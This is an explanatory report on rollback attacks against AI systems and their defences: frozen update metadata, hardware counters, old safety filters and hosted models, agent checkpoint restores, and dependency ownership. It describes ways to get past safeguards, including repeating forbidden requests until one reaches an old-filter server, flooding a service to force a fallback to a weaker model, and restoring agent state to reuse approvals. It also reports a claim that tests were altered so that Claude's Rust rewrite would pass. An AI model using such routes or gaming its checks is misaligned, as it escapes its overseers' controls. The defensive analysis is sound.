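On Tuesday the vendor releases filter 8 with timestamp 141. The attacker now blocks the real server and keeps answering the device's requests with Monday's timestamp, 140. This passes the rollback check because 140 equals the stored number. TUF treats an equal number as normal, since most checks find nothing new, so the client ends the update without an error. Monday's timestamp expires on Thursday morning, and the device can then warn that it may be missing updates. It still can't get filter 8 until it reaches an honest server, but the delay has gone unnoticed for at most three days.

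Programmers can easily get the expiry check wrong. In The Update Framework's list of steps, the client ends the update before this check if the downloaded timestamp has the same version number as the stored one. A program that followed the list exactly would check the expiry dates of new timestamps only, so it could keep accepting an expired timestamp until its root record expired, which can take years. The client should also check the expiry date of its stored timestamp.

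Someone who steals the timestamp key could prolong the freeze by signing new timestamps for snapshot 7. The snapshot's own expiry date limits this attack, so the vendor shouldn't give snapshots very long lifetimes.

Suppose filter 8 blocks harmless medical questions, and the vendor decides that version 6 was the last good one. To restore it, the vendor lists the version 6 file in a new targets record numbered 9, then signs snapshot 9 and the next timestamp. Devices holding filter 7 or 8 install that file as version 9. If the vendor republished the old records for version 6, every device would reject them, just as it would reject an attacker's.

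A reissued version 6 can be the same file with the same hash, unless the file contains its own version number and the vendor has to rebuild it. If version 7 fixed a security flaw, reissuing version 6 unchanged would bring the flaw back, so the vendor must add the fix first. Devices can't distinguish the vendor's update from one signed by a thief with the targets keys. Reissuing an old version therefore needs the same independent approval as any other release, even when staff are in a hurry to undo a mistake.

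### A check that compared against zero

Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-29173* (2022) describes a flaw in the rollback protection of go-tuf, an implementation of TUF in the Go programming language. For every role except root, go-tuf ignored its stored records and compared new version numbers with a default value of zero. Any genuine version number is greater than zero, so the check always passed. In the example, the device would have compared snapshot 5 with 0 instead of 7 and accepted it.

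The program also saved timestamps and snapshots as trusted before confirming that the records they named had the right versions, so a failed update could replace the version numbers that a later check would need. Version 0.3.0 fixed both flaws, and upgrading was the only remedy.

The description covers only the version checks. If the expiry check still worked, an attacker without keys could replay only records that hadn't yet expired, so short lifetimes would have limited the damage. A normal update test would not have found the fault, because a genuine update would pass even a broken comparison. Developers should also test that the client refuses an older release with valid signatures and unexpired records, and repeat the test after restarting the client to confirm that it reads its stored version numbers.

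### The cost of expiry dates

Expiry dates can cause outages. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, Sigstore's introduction to the framework, calls them "by far the most controversial part". If the vendor's signing process fails and nobody notices, the timestamps expire and every client shows a warning or an error, even without an attack. The introduction advises signing two or three times as often as necessary and raising an alert on every failure. With the three-day lifetime above, daily signing can fail two days in a row without affecting users. A seven-day lifetime would allow six failures, but it would also let an attacker freeze the device for up to seven days.

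The author doesn't recommend the scheme for most open-source projects, which have nobody on call to repair it. A company that runs an AI service already has staff on duty at all hours, so the burden is smaller.

The vendor also has to decide what a device does once its timestamp has expired, a choice that TUF leaves to the application. For a safety filter, the best response is probably to keep the current filter running and alert the administrator. Switching the filter off would help the attacker more than a rollback would. Shutting down the whole system would let anyone who can cut its network connection disable it.

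Expiry also depends on the device's clock, unlike the version checks. The Update Framework notes that many users' clocks seem to be wrong, and an attacker who can set a clock back can hide a freeze.

### Counters that cannot go back

A TUF client keeps its version numbers in ordinary storage, where someone with administrator rights can edit or delete them. A stronger design records the lowest acceptable version in hardware.

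NVIDIA's Jetson line of small computers, which run AI in machines such as robots, uses fuses to prevent a return to older software. A fuse is a bit in the processor that software can change from 0 to 1 but never back. According to NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, the device compares a number in the software with the number in the fuses when it starts up. If the two are equal, the software runs. If the software's number is higher, the software runs and the device sets more fuses to 1 to match. If it is lower, the device stops.

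The processor has too few fuses to cover every part of the start-up software. On the Jetson models that NVIDIA describes, the device maker's fuses protect one signed configuration table, which lists the minimum version of each part that loads later. In NVIDIA's example, the table sets a minimum of version 3 for the UEFI firmware, which starts the operating system. When an engineer installs version 1, the device reports at the next start that the firmware is version 1 instead of the expected version 3.

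To raise a minimum version, the device maker must issue a new table with a higher version number, because otherwise an attacker could put the old table back. The device burns fuses for the new table only if the maker has first burned a separate opt-in fuse. If the maker skips that step, an attacker could restore an older table and the lower minimums it contains.

The table has 128 fuses and each increase uses one. Monthly increases would use them up in less than eleven years, and weekly increases in about two and a half. A maker can save fuses by raising the number only for releases that fix a security flaw. Android's number similarly rises as developers discover and fix flaws, according to the Android Open Source Project. Suppose versions 7 and 8 of some firmware both have security number 3, and version 9 has number 4. An owner can go back from version 8 to 7, but not from version 9 to 8.

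An attacker could also abuse the counter by running software that burns every fuse, leaving the device unable to run any existing release. This is the hardware equivalent of a fast-forward attack. On its car computers, NVIDIA can lock the fuses before the operating system starts. *Ratcheting*, NVIDIA's guide to the computers' start-up software, describes this as a way to prevent "malicious over-ratcheting".

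The main drawback of hardware counters is that owners can no longer go back to an older version if an update drains the battery, breaks a graphics driver or removes a feature they liked. In January 2026 the phone maker OnePlus introduced such a counter, which Android Authority described as "removing that undo button". Some owners who tried to install older software, or an operating system from another developer, ended up with phones that no longer worked.

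In *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), OnePlus told Android Authority that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security and would allow them again in its next routine update. It referred owners who wanted to downgrade sooner to its after-sales service. An update can't restore a burned fuse, so if the affected phones have burned theirs, OnePlus would probably have to reissue the older software with a higher security number, much as the filter vendor reissued version 6 as version 9.

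A hardware counter that blocks older software can't distinguish a phone's owner from a thief, so it prevents both from installing old versions, even though the owner is authorised to do so. This restriction is easier to justify for firmware, where an old flaw can defeat every other safeguard, than for an application that the vendor can easily update again.

Device makers can reduce the risk from a bad update by keeping two copies of the start-up software. When the two copies on a Jetson have different version numbers, the device raises its counter only to the lower number, so the older copy can still start while the maker tests the newer one.

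The machines that run large models can have the same restriction. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on servers that use confidential computing with its Hopper graphics chips. The document gives no reason, and lack of support doesn't necessarily mean that the hardware would block the downgrade.

An update can be irreversible for other reasons too. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* page for its DGX H100 and H200 servers warns that one component, the retimer, can't return to an earlier firmware bundle once it has version 26.07.2. The retimer firmware is identical in both bundles, so the restriction doesn't block any older code, and NVIDIA calls it a design limitation. Before updating, operators should check whether they can go back, and they should try new firmware on a few machines before installing it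 on all of them.

### Retiring old clients

A vendor can also make old clients stop working. OpenAI did this to its Mac applications twice in 2026, with cut-off dates of 8 May and 12 June, after the Axios and TanStack attacks put its signing certificates at risk. It had found no flaw in the old applications.

In April, OpenAI listed 0.119.0 as the first release of Codex CLI, the terminal version of its coding agent, signed with the new certificate. In May, it listed 0.130.0 as the last release signed with the certificate it was then retiring. Users who installed 0.119.0 to meet the first deadline therefore had to update again by the second, five weeks later.

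OpenAI waited about a month each time before revoking a certificate, to give people time to update their applications with the built-in updater. After the revocation, macOS might block new downloads and first launches of every application signed with that certificate. The block on new notarizations kept the risk low in the meantime, and OpenAI promised to revoke the certificates sooner if it saw anyone misuse them.

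That reasoning would not work for an old client with a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Apple notarized the old client when it was new, so stopping new notarizations would not block it, and each day of delay would leave users exposed. In that case, the vendor should allow much less time, perhaps a few days.

Revocation can also frighten users. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI-Apps auf dem Mac*, drawing on the German outlet heise, reports that after the May date macOS sometimes told users that old copies of ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser contained malware. macOS moved these copies to the Trash, in some cases right after a restart, before the user had opened them. Nobody had found malware in them. A vendor planning a revocation should tell users about such warnings in advance, because people who learn that a malware warning was false may ignore a real one.

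Revoking a certificate is also an imprecise way to prevent rollbacks. It disables every release signed with that certificate, including safe ones, but doesn't affect releases signed with the next certificate. If OpenAI found a serious flaw in a Codex release signed with the newest certificate, an attacker could still reinstall that release on a Mac. OpenAI told users of its Windows and iOS applications that they didn't need to do anything, so the cut-off dates didn't disable any old versions on those platforms.

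The vendor's server can target versions more precisely by refusing requests from clients below a minimum version. This stops a third party who has simply reinstalled a genuine old client, because that client sends its real version number, but a modified client can send any number. A coding agent can do very little without replies from the model, so refusing its requests also makes many of its flaws harmless, such as one that lets commands escape their restrictions. Flaws that can be exploited before the client contacts the server remain, so the old copy should still be removed from the machine.

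Vendors can retire a client in a more orderly way when there is no emergency. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT Classic app getting killed off, in favor of desktop app* (2026) reported on 2 November that OpenAI would switch off its older Mac application on 30 January 2027, which gave users almost three months to move. Following TUF's principle that trust should expire unless someone renews it, a vendor could go further and announce each client's end date at release, so that customers could plan for it and old versions would not stay in use by default.

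### Old filters and old hosted models

Outsiders can't easily roll back a filter on the vendor's servers, because they would first have to get into the system that installs it. But an update may not reach every server at once. If 5 of 100 servers still run the old filter and each request goes to a random server, someone who sends the same forbidden request 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of reaching an old server at least once (1 − 0.95^20). The system that distributes requests should therefore skip any server whose filter is below a minimum version. That minimum needs the same protection as the filter, since anyone who can lower it can bring the old filter back.

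Vendors often keep old hosted models available for a time because business customers test their software with a particular model, and a replacement may answer differently. Anyone with access can then choose the old model by name. This is not an unauthorised change, but newer attacks may get past the refusals the model learned in its original training.

An older model is sometimes safer than its replacement, as the earlier version of GPT-4o was when OpenAI withdrew a faulty update in 2025. The vendor should therefore test each model it still offers against current attacks, instead of relying on results from when the model was released. It can also screen requests to old models with its newest filters. This doesn't change the models, so answers to ordinary requests should stay the same. If an old model still fails the tests with these filters, the vendor can limit it to existing customers with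 a low risk of misuse and set a date for its removal.

Third parties can also switch users to an old model. Many services offer a general name, such as "latest", that the vendor's settings connect to a particular model. A person who edits that setting can return everyone who uses that name to an older model without changing any weights or breaking any signature. The setting is part of the base software, so a change to it needs the same approval as a new release. Malware on a customer's computer could also edit a coding agent's settings file so that the agent requests an old model. The vendor can prevent this by letting the customer's administrator choose which models the account may use and enforcing that choice on the server.

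If a service automatically moves requests to an older model when the newest is overloaded, an attacker can flood the service to get the older model's weaker safeguards. The vendor can set a minimum version for this fallback too, and return an error when no model at or above it is available.

None of these measures affects weights that people have already downloaded. If a company runs downloaded models and its loader accepts only weights with listed hashes, the company should remove a model's hash from the list when it replaces the model. Otherwise someone with access to the storage could put the old weights back and the loader would accept them.

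## Restoring an agent's saved state safely

An AI agent has a state, separate from its software, that can be restored to an earlier version. The state includes the conversation so far, the notes the agent keeps in memory, the files it has edited and the permissions people have given it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also includes credentials, lists of unfinished tasks and commitments to outsiders, such as a half-completed purchase. Its survey of 435 works found that researchers have focused more on helping agents accumulate and retrieve this state than on controlling or recovering it.

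Restarting a long task from the beginning wastes work, so many agent products save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that let it resume after a crash or a mistake. Restoring a checkpoint can remove a safeguard even when every program on the machine is up to date. For example, the old state may contain a permission that the user has since withdrawn. If the saved state includes standing instructions or permission settings, restoring it also changes the base software.

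### What a checkpoint contains

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 agent systems and sorted their checkpoints by what a restore brings back.

Framework checkpoints save the messages, intermediate results and pending steps tracked by the agent's framework, the library that developers used to build the agent. LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every step of a workflow, and CrewAI by default saves one after each completed task. Neither saves the files that the agent edits.

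Coding agents commonly take workspace checkpoints, which save the project's files. Hermes takes one before the agent writes to a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive, but leaves out any file larger than 10 megabytes. Cline takes one after file changes and terminal commands, and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.

Machine checkpoints, which the cloud service E2B offers, are the most complete kind. They save the whole disk and memory of an isolated computer, including its running programs. Because this includes the client, its libraries and the operating system, restoring an old checkpoint undoes every security fix installed since it was saved, just as a software rollback does. The operator should install those fixes again before the agent resumes.

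None of these checkpoints includes the outside world, so a restore can't unsend an email, cancel a payment or rehire an employee. Google's documentation for its agent toolkit warns developers about this, as *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### How a true verdict ends up on the wrong files

Wu and colleagues built a case in which a user asks Hermes to remove malware from a project, check the result and release it. The table shows what happens to the files and the verdict.

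| Step | Files in the project | Verdict in the agent's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes saves a checkpoint before the edit | Infected | None |
| The agent deletes the malware | Clean | None |
| The agent runs the security check | Clean | Passed |
| A later step fails, and the user restores the checkpoint | Infected | Passed |
| The agent resumes and releases the project | Infected | Passed |

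The restore put the old files back, but Hermes removes only the most recent turn of the conversation, so the verdict from the earlier security check stayed in the conversation. The agent therefore had no reason to repeat the check and released malware as verified, even though the check had given the right answer and the checkpoint was a faithful copy.

A simple fix is to store a hash of the checked files with the verdict. Before the release, a program hashes the current files and compares the two hashes. After the restore, the hashes would differ, so the program would run the check again.

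Wu and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity, which requires that the results, decisions, assumptions and effects an agent carries through a restore fit together as they would in some valid run without a restore. A restore can break this by combining things that could not occur together in any valid run, such as infected files and a passed check. It can also produce a state that is plausible in itself but allows a step that no valid run would, such as a second payment under one approval.

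They describe five ways in which this happens:

- With incomplete coverage, the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. An agent might record that it validated a settings file, then resume after a crash with a fresh, unvalidated copy of the file. The malware case also belongs here, because the workspace checkpoint did not include the verdict.
- With an inconsistent checkpoint, the saved parts come from different moments. For example, the conversation records that the tests passed, but the files date from before the fix that the tests examined.
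- With an external mismatch, the outside world has changed since the checkpoint. An agent might restore a list of people allowed to receive confidential documents and send them to someone who has left the company.
- With unbound replay, the agent repeats a step and gets a different result, while earlier approvals stay in force. Suppose a random selection of tests catches a defect 70 per cent of the time. If someone restores and repeats the step until they have had five tries, the chance that at least one try misses the defect is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent.
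- With an unrecorded effect, the agent did something outside, but the restore erased its record of having done it. It may then do the same thing twice, or lose track of a password it created.

### How often restores went wrong

Wu and colleagues tested LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B on 347 tasks each, for a total of 1,735 runs. Of these tasks, 241 came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs such as configuring systems and writing software. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involved operating systems, databases and a simulated household. Every run used the model DeepSeek-v4.

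Four AI agents did the analysis. One recorded each run, another worked out which steps depended on which data, and a third listed suspected failures. The fourth restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the product's own restore function and confirmed a failure only if it occurred. For unbound replay, this agent repeated the later steps three times. The researchers then inspected all the cases by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 99.5 per cent of them.

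The table shows in how many of its 347 runs each system had each failure.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 1,166 (67%) |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 489 (28%) |
| External mismatch | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 198 (11%) |
| Unbound replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 1,174 (68%) |
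| Unrecorded effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 40 (2%) |

E2B had neither of the first two failures because it saves files and memory together. Hermes and Cline save files but can restore them without the matching conversation, which explains their many inconsistent checkpoints. Unrecorded effects were rare mainly because few tasks used an outside service, so an agent that pays invoices would probably have many more.

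These figures measure unreliable recovery more than security holes. The researchers counted a piece of state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, which covers a lot of ordinary data. They built working attacks from all 30 confirmed failures they sampled, but those attacks assumed that the agent had already loaded instructions written by the attacker. The table also doesn't rank the products, because checkpoint timing differed. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call.

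They also built three complete attacks. In Hermes, the agent released the infected project as verified. In Cline, a forwarding rule the user authorised only for a test mailbox ended up on the mailbox that represented the user's real one. In LangGraph, the agent paid an invoice twice under one approval. The attacker controlled either a set of instructions the agent loaded or an outside service it consulted, and never altered a checkpoint.

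Saving an agent's progress before it acts, instead of after, can prevent double payment, but the agent may then skip the payment entirely. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action it had never performed. The rates are high because the tests forced a failure that would be rare in normal use, but an attacker who can trigger failures can time them to happen at that point.

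A product's documentation may also be wrong about what happens on resume. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run continues without repeating completed work. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks and found that CrewAI 1.15.2 did repeat completed steps, including those with outside effects. LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat recorded work after a pause for approval, but did after Khan killed the process. When several processes answered the same pending approval at once, the approved action usually ran once for each process. This also happened with processes on two separate machines.

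### When somebody forces the restore

In all the cases so far, a user or the framework restores the agent for a legitimate reason. Sometimes the power fails at a bad moment without any attack. In other cases, an outsider causes the failure and relies on the normal recovery to do the damage.

An employee with access to the rewind function can misuse it directly. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete a customer's data, carries out the deletion, then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and has it delete a different customer's data. The employee is allowed to use the rewind function, but nobody authorised the second deletion.

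The machine's operator has still more power, even when confidential computing protects the program's memory. Attestation shows which program has started, but not whether the data on the disk is up to date. The operator can copy the encrypted disk, later crash the program, restore the copy and restart it. The old data passes every integrity check because the program itself wrote it.

*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and keeps the count on disk. If the operator restores a copy of the disk from before the first guess, the program allows ten more guesses. For a four-digit PIN, 1,000 rounds are enough to try all 10,000 possibilities. The program can't distinguish this from a restart after an ordinary crash, because in both cases it starts up and finds a valid disk.

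An agent has the same problem if its memory includes a spending limit, a list of blocked recipients or a note that the user has withdrawn a permission.

### Keeping the newest version number out of reach

The basic defence is a counter that can only go up. The program increases it each time it saves its state and stores the new value in the saved copy. If the counter is at 42 and the disk contains copy 41, the program does not continue. Fuses like those in NVIDIA's Jetson computers would not be enough, because an agent that saved its state every minute would use up all 128 in a little over two hours.

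*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes two weaknesses of a counter inside one machine. If the power fails after the counter reaches 42 but before copy 42 is safely on the disk, the program finds copy 41 and wrongly treats the crash as an attack. The counter also belongs to one server, so the program can't simply move to another. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues report in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) that the newest Intel and AMD designs have no built-in counter of this kind.

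Several machines can jointly store the reference. In *ROTE* (2017), processors on different machines help each other remember the newest version, and an attacker has to reset all of them to succeed. This helps only if no single operator controls all the machines. Chu and colleagues went further and copied the disk's writes to other machines, so that a program can recover the missing data instead of refusing to start. Their system works with unmodified programs and slowed them by at most 19 per cent in most tests. Throughput fell by 71 per cent in a test that simulated a mail server constantly forcing data onto the disk.

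A counter that rejects every old state also blocks restores that the owner wants. Rebound, a system by Burke and colleagues, accepts an old version if an authorised person requests it and the rules allow it. It records the restore as a new entry in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The newest sealed record also covers the history of earlier versions, so an attacker can't show the administrator an outdated list. The owner can also make a compromised version permanently unavailable. In tests on software releases, Rebound added less than a second to simple builds and under 5 per cent to the time long builds took. Burke and colleagues did not test it on AI agents.

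*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a coding agent. The system hashes the agent's tool descriptions, instructions and conversation, and keeps the sequence of hashes in a ledger on other protected machines. Before each request, it hashes the local copies again and stops if the result differs from the newest entry. To avoid mistaking a crash for an attack, it saves a sealed note of each intended change before updating the ledger. After a crash, it compares the note with the ledger and either discards the change or finishes it.

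In one test, a memory file listed which code-review service could receive confidential code. An old version approved an outside service, and the current version had withdrawn that approval. After an attacker restored the old version, the unprotected agent sent the code to the outside service in all 10 trials. It also did so every time with four of five existing defences, and seven times with the fifth. Those defences look for malicious content or check that each record is genuine, and the old file was harmless and genuine. With ElephantAgent, the code never leaked.

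ElephantAgent also blocked all 10 attempts to change a tool's description after the user had approved it, and 140 attacks on its own machinery. It made coding tasks take 2 to 7 per cent longer, excluding variation in the model's response time. The researchers tested only one model, with ten trials per attack, but ElephantAgent blocked each attack by comparing hashes exactly, so a different model should make little difference.

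Jin and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the system's protection. It doesn't normally cover project files, so it would probably not have stopped the malware case, where the conversation was current and only the files were old. It doesn't prevent an agent from repeating a payment after a crash. It also stops the agent whenever it can't reach the ledger, so an operator can still shut the agent down, though anyone who controls the machine could do that anyway.

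### Actions that cannot be undone and permissions that should not return

Services have long guarded against duplicate requests by having the caller attach a unique reference to each one. If a bank receives the same reference twice, it pays only once. This can fail with language models because the model writes the request again after a restore and may generate a new reference.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code connected to an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated payment references. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The program around the model should therefore create the reference, for example from the invoice number, and save it before the payment.

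Their proposed defence, ACRFence, records every irreversible action in a log kept outside the agent's saved state. After a restore, a small model compares each new request with the log. If a request means the same as a logged one, the agent gets the recorded reply and the action is not repeated. If it differs, for instance in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues measured only the attacks and have not built the defence, so nobody knows how often the small model would misjudge a request or how easily an attacker could fool it.

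The evidence for protecting approvals is better, although the experiment was tiny. When the simulated approval service checked only an approval's signature, the agent reused an approval in both attempts. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. The list works because it is stored on the server, so restoring the agent doesn't affect it.

An unused approval can also become stale. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several production coding agents keep a user's approvals in force across tasks and sessions. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where one session waited for approval to write to a file while another session changed that file. The late approval then let the first session overwrite the newer version. In a controlled test, all 160 conflicting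 writes were blocked when each approval was tied to the version of the file that the user had seen.

### Judging a resume procedure

Someone assessing a product can ask the questions below and test the answers with dummy accounts and files.

- What goes back and what stays? The vendor should be able to say this for the conversation, memory, files, permissions, running programs and each outside service. Where a product can restore these separately, test each combination.
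- Does every verdict identify what it covers? Let the agent check a clean folder, put back a version that should fail and resume. The agent should repeat the check.
- What happens to an action that finished just before a crash? Kill the process between a test payment and the next checkpoint, then count the payments. Testing only a pause for approval isn't enough, because LangGraph repeated recorded work after a crash but not after a pause.
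- Can one approval work twice? Answer the same request from two processes at once, then restore the agent to the moment after the approval and try again. Khan built and tested an optional fix for LangGraph that lets one process through and refuses the rest.
- Does the agent recheck facts about the outside world? Change a recipient list or switch the active account before resuming. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 vague references in saved states, the commonest being "now", so a checkpoint should record exact times, names and versions.
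- Can someone keep restoring until a check passes? The system should save the result of a random check before acting on it, and limit or report repeated restores.
- Do two restores of the same checkpoint skip and repeat the same steps? Khan treats this as a basic requirement, along with refusing to save a state that is missing required data.
- Can the machine's operator supply an old copy? Copy the agent's storage, let it work for a while, then put the copy back and restart. If the agent continues without a warning, the record of its newest state is either missing or on the same disk.
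- Who can order a restore, and where is the record of it? The log should be out of reach of the person who ordered the restore, and versions that the owner has withdrawn should stay unavailable.
- Which software and permissions apply after the restore? The operator should reapply current security fixes, filters and permission settings before the agent takes its first step.

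## Buying, copying or depending on the software underneath

Much of an AI system's base software comes from people the vendor doesn't employ. The vendor can limit what these outsiders can do to its product by pinning versions, checking hashes and waiting before adopting new releases, but the outsiders still control their own projects. A vendor with enough money can also buy a project it depends on. Anthropic bought Bun, the runtime inside Claude Code, in December 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Astral, whose tools many Python programmers rely on.

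### The security argument for ownership

A dependency usually runs with all the permissions of the product that includes it, and its owner decides who may publish updates. A vendor that buys the dependency therefore has one fewer outsider who could change its product, though each part of this argument needs qualification.

The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code’s $1B ARR* reports that Claude Code reaches millions of users as a Bun executable. Bun can therefore read every file and open every connection that the client can. Claude Code isolates its shell commands, but this doesn't restrict Bun, which runs the code that sets up the isolation. A tool that an agent merely calls, such as Astral's uv, which installs Python packages, is easier to restrict because the agent starts it as a separate command, which the operating system can limit. A malicious uv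 could still do a lot of damage, because it chooses which code is installed.

The owner of an open-source project controls the accounts that publish it, but a new release of Bun doesn't reach Claude Code's users until Anthropic adopts it. Any vendor that pins its dependencies by hash can likewise refuse an update. A vendor that buys the project can also choose who may write to its repository, require a second approval for changes and assign its own engineers to fix flaws. This control is valuable because few vendors read all the code they adopt.

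Anthropic's purchase of Bun also removes only one outside publisher. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's founder, lists the outside libraries built into Bun, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser, Google's encryption library BoringSSL and the database SQLite. Anthropic bought none of these, and they also run with the client's full permissions. Suppose a product depends on 200 independent publishers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of releasing something malicious in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. Buying one of the 200 lowers that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Buying a publisher makes a real difference only if it is much riskier than the rest or its software is much harder to isolate or replace.

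Outsiders also keep writing code for a project after a company buys it. The owner's staff decide which changes to accept, but owning the project doesn't ensure that they review them carefully. Amazon, for example, released a version of its own Amazon Q extension that contained a destructive instruction written by an outsider.

Finally, buying a project makes the buyer a more attractive target. The malware that infected two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026 would have been a bigger problem if those employees could also have published uv. People downloaded uv more than 126 million times in a month, or about 2,900 times a minute. A malicious version that stayed up for 31 minutes, as the first fake Agent Framework package did, could have been downloaded about 90,000 times. A buyer can avoid adding to the risk by keeping the publishing rights for the purchased project separate from those for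 its own products.

### Why Anthropic bought Bun

Claude Code had used Bun since July 2025. When Anthropic announced the purchase on 2 December, it promised Claude Code's users "faster performance, improved stability, and new capabilities" but didn't mention security. Sumner came closest to the ownership argument when he explained, according to The Decoder, that Anthropic has a direct interest in keeping Bun fast, stable and reliable because Claude Code depends on it. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, also saw the Bun purchase as mainly a way to keep a crucial dependency actively maintained.

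These are reasons to worry about Bun being abandoned. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep third parties out of its base software, but that is an inference. Bun's finances make it more plausible. The company had raised $26 million but had no revenue. It could have kept going for another four years, but other companies had shown interest in buying it. If Anthropic had declined to buy Bun, a competitor might have ended up owning the program that runs Claude Code.

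Buying the underlying software frees the buyer from depending on an outside company, but it can leave the software's other users dependent on a competitor. OpenCode, another coding agent, also runs on Bun, so its developers now depend on a rival instead of a start-up.

In a post quoted in *Anthropic Acquires Bun* (2025), Sumner promised that Bun would keep its permissive MIT licence, its team and its public development on GitHub. Ten months later, in October 2026, Bun was still releasing new versions to everyone. In *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), Sumner announced fixes for 166 issues. Monthly downloads had grown from 7 million at the time of the purchase to 22 million by July 2026.

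### The rewrite in Rust

The largest change to Bun under Anthropic came in May 2026. Bun's developers had written most of it in Zig, a programming language that relies on programmers to release memory correctly. Mistakes can let a program use memory it has already released, which causes crashes and sometimes lets an attacker run their own code. Sumner was tired of fixing these mistakes one at a time, so he had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most such mistakes.

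The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at a time. At least two other copies reviewed the work of each copy that wrote code. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to find faults. Sumner estimates that the work cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that on 5 May Sumner played down talk of a move to Rust and suggested that the new code might never become part of Bun. He merged the code on 14 May. Outsiders could follow every step but had no say in the decision.

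Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June. Willison (2026), in *3 posts tagged “jarred-sumner”*, confirmed this in July by searching an installed copy of Claude Code. The copy contained the version number 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust source files, while the newest ordinary release of Bun was still 1.3.14. Bun (2026) announced version 1.4 on 20 August, 64 days after Claude Code switched. Until then, Bun's other users stayed on the Zig version released on 12 May unless they chose to install a test release.

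An owner can therefore give its own customers a fix weeks before anyone else. With open-source code, this can leave other users temporarily worse off, because attackers can see the fix before those users get it. But Claude Code's users were also the first to run a million new lines of code, so any serious mistake would have reached them first.

A million-line change is too large for a person to read, so the kind of independent approval that would have caught the Amazon Q instruction wasn't possible here. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of them. After the merge, Anthropic's security tool examined the code in 11 rounds. Fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of unusual inputs, has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes.

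Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One involved checks that developers write for use during testing. In Bun's Zig code, any instruction inside such a check ran in every version of the program. The Rust command that looks the same is removed from the released version, along with everything inside it. One of those checks contained a necessary step, so a feature worked in the test version and broke in the released one. A permission check written that way would also have been removed, so developers should run their tests on the same file that users will receive.

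Rewriting Bun in Rust also added checks that the Zig version had left out on macOS and Linux, which stop the program from writing past the end of a list. When an old bug of this kind surfaced after the rewrite, Bun stopped with an error instead of overwriting memory.

Critics cited by Techzine complained that the developers had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were reporting faults that the Zig version didn't have. The 19 known faults support the second complaint. The first is harder to judge because some tests did need to change. For example, one test required Bun to give up on a file with 25,000 nested levels, but the Rust version needed less memory and read it successfully. The old and new tests are both public, so outsiders can compare them. Most of the favourable evidence comes from Sumner, who now works for Anthropic.

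### OpenAI and Astral

Astral makes uv, the code checker Ruff and the type checker ty. OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 19 March, saying it would "accelerate our work on Codex" and help its coding agent take part in the whole software development process. Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, wrote in the company's announcement that building at the frontier of AI and software was the best way to make programming more productive. Neither company mentioned security.

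The security argument fits this deal less well than it fits Bun. Willison points out that the terminal version of Codex is a Rust program, so it doesn't run on Astral's Python tools. He thinks OpenAI probably wanted both the products and the engineers. Astral also had its own measures for securing how it builds, tests and publishes software, which it described publicly after attacks on other developers' tools. OpenAI therefore wouldn't necessarily make uv safer by owning it.

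The deal may not have closed. It needed regulatory approval, and the two companies were to stay separate until then. In late October 2026, Astral's home page still described an agreement to join OpenAI, and neither company seems to have announced a closing. The page may be out of date, so a customer who needs to know who controls uv should ask the companies.

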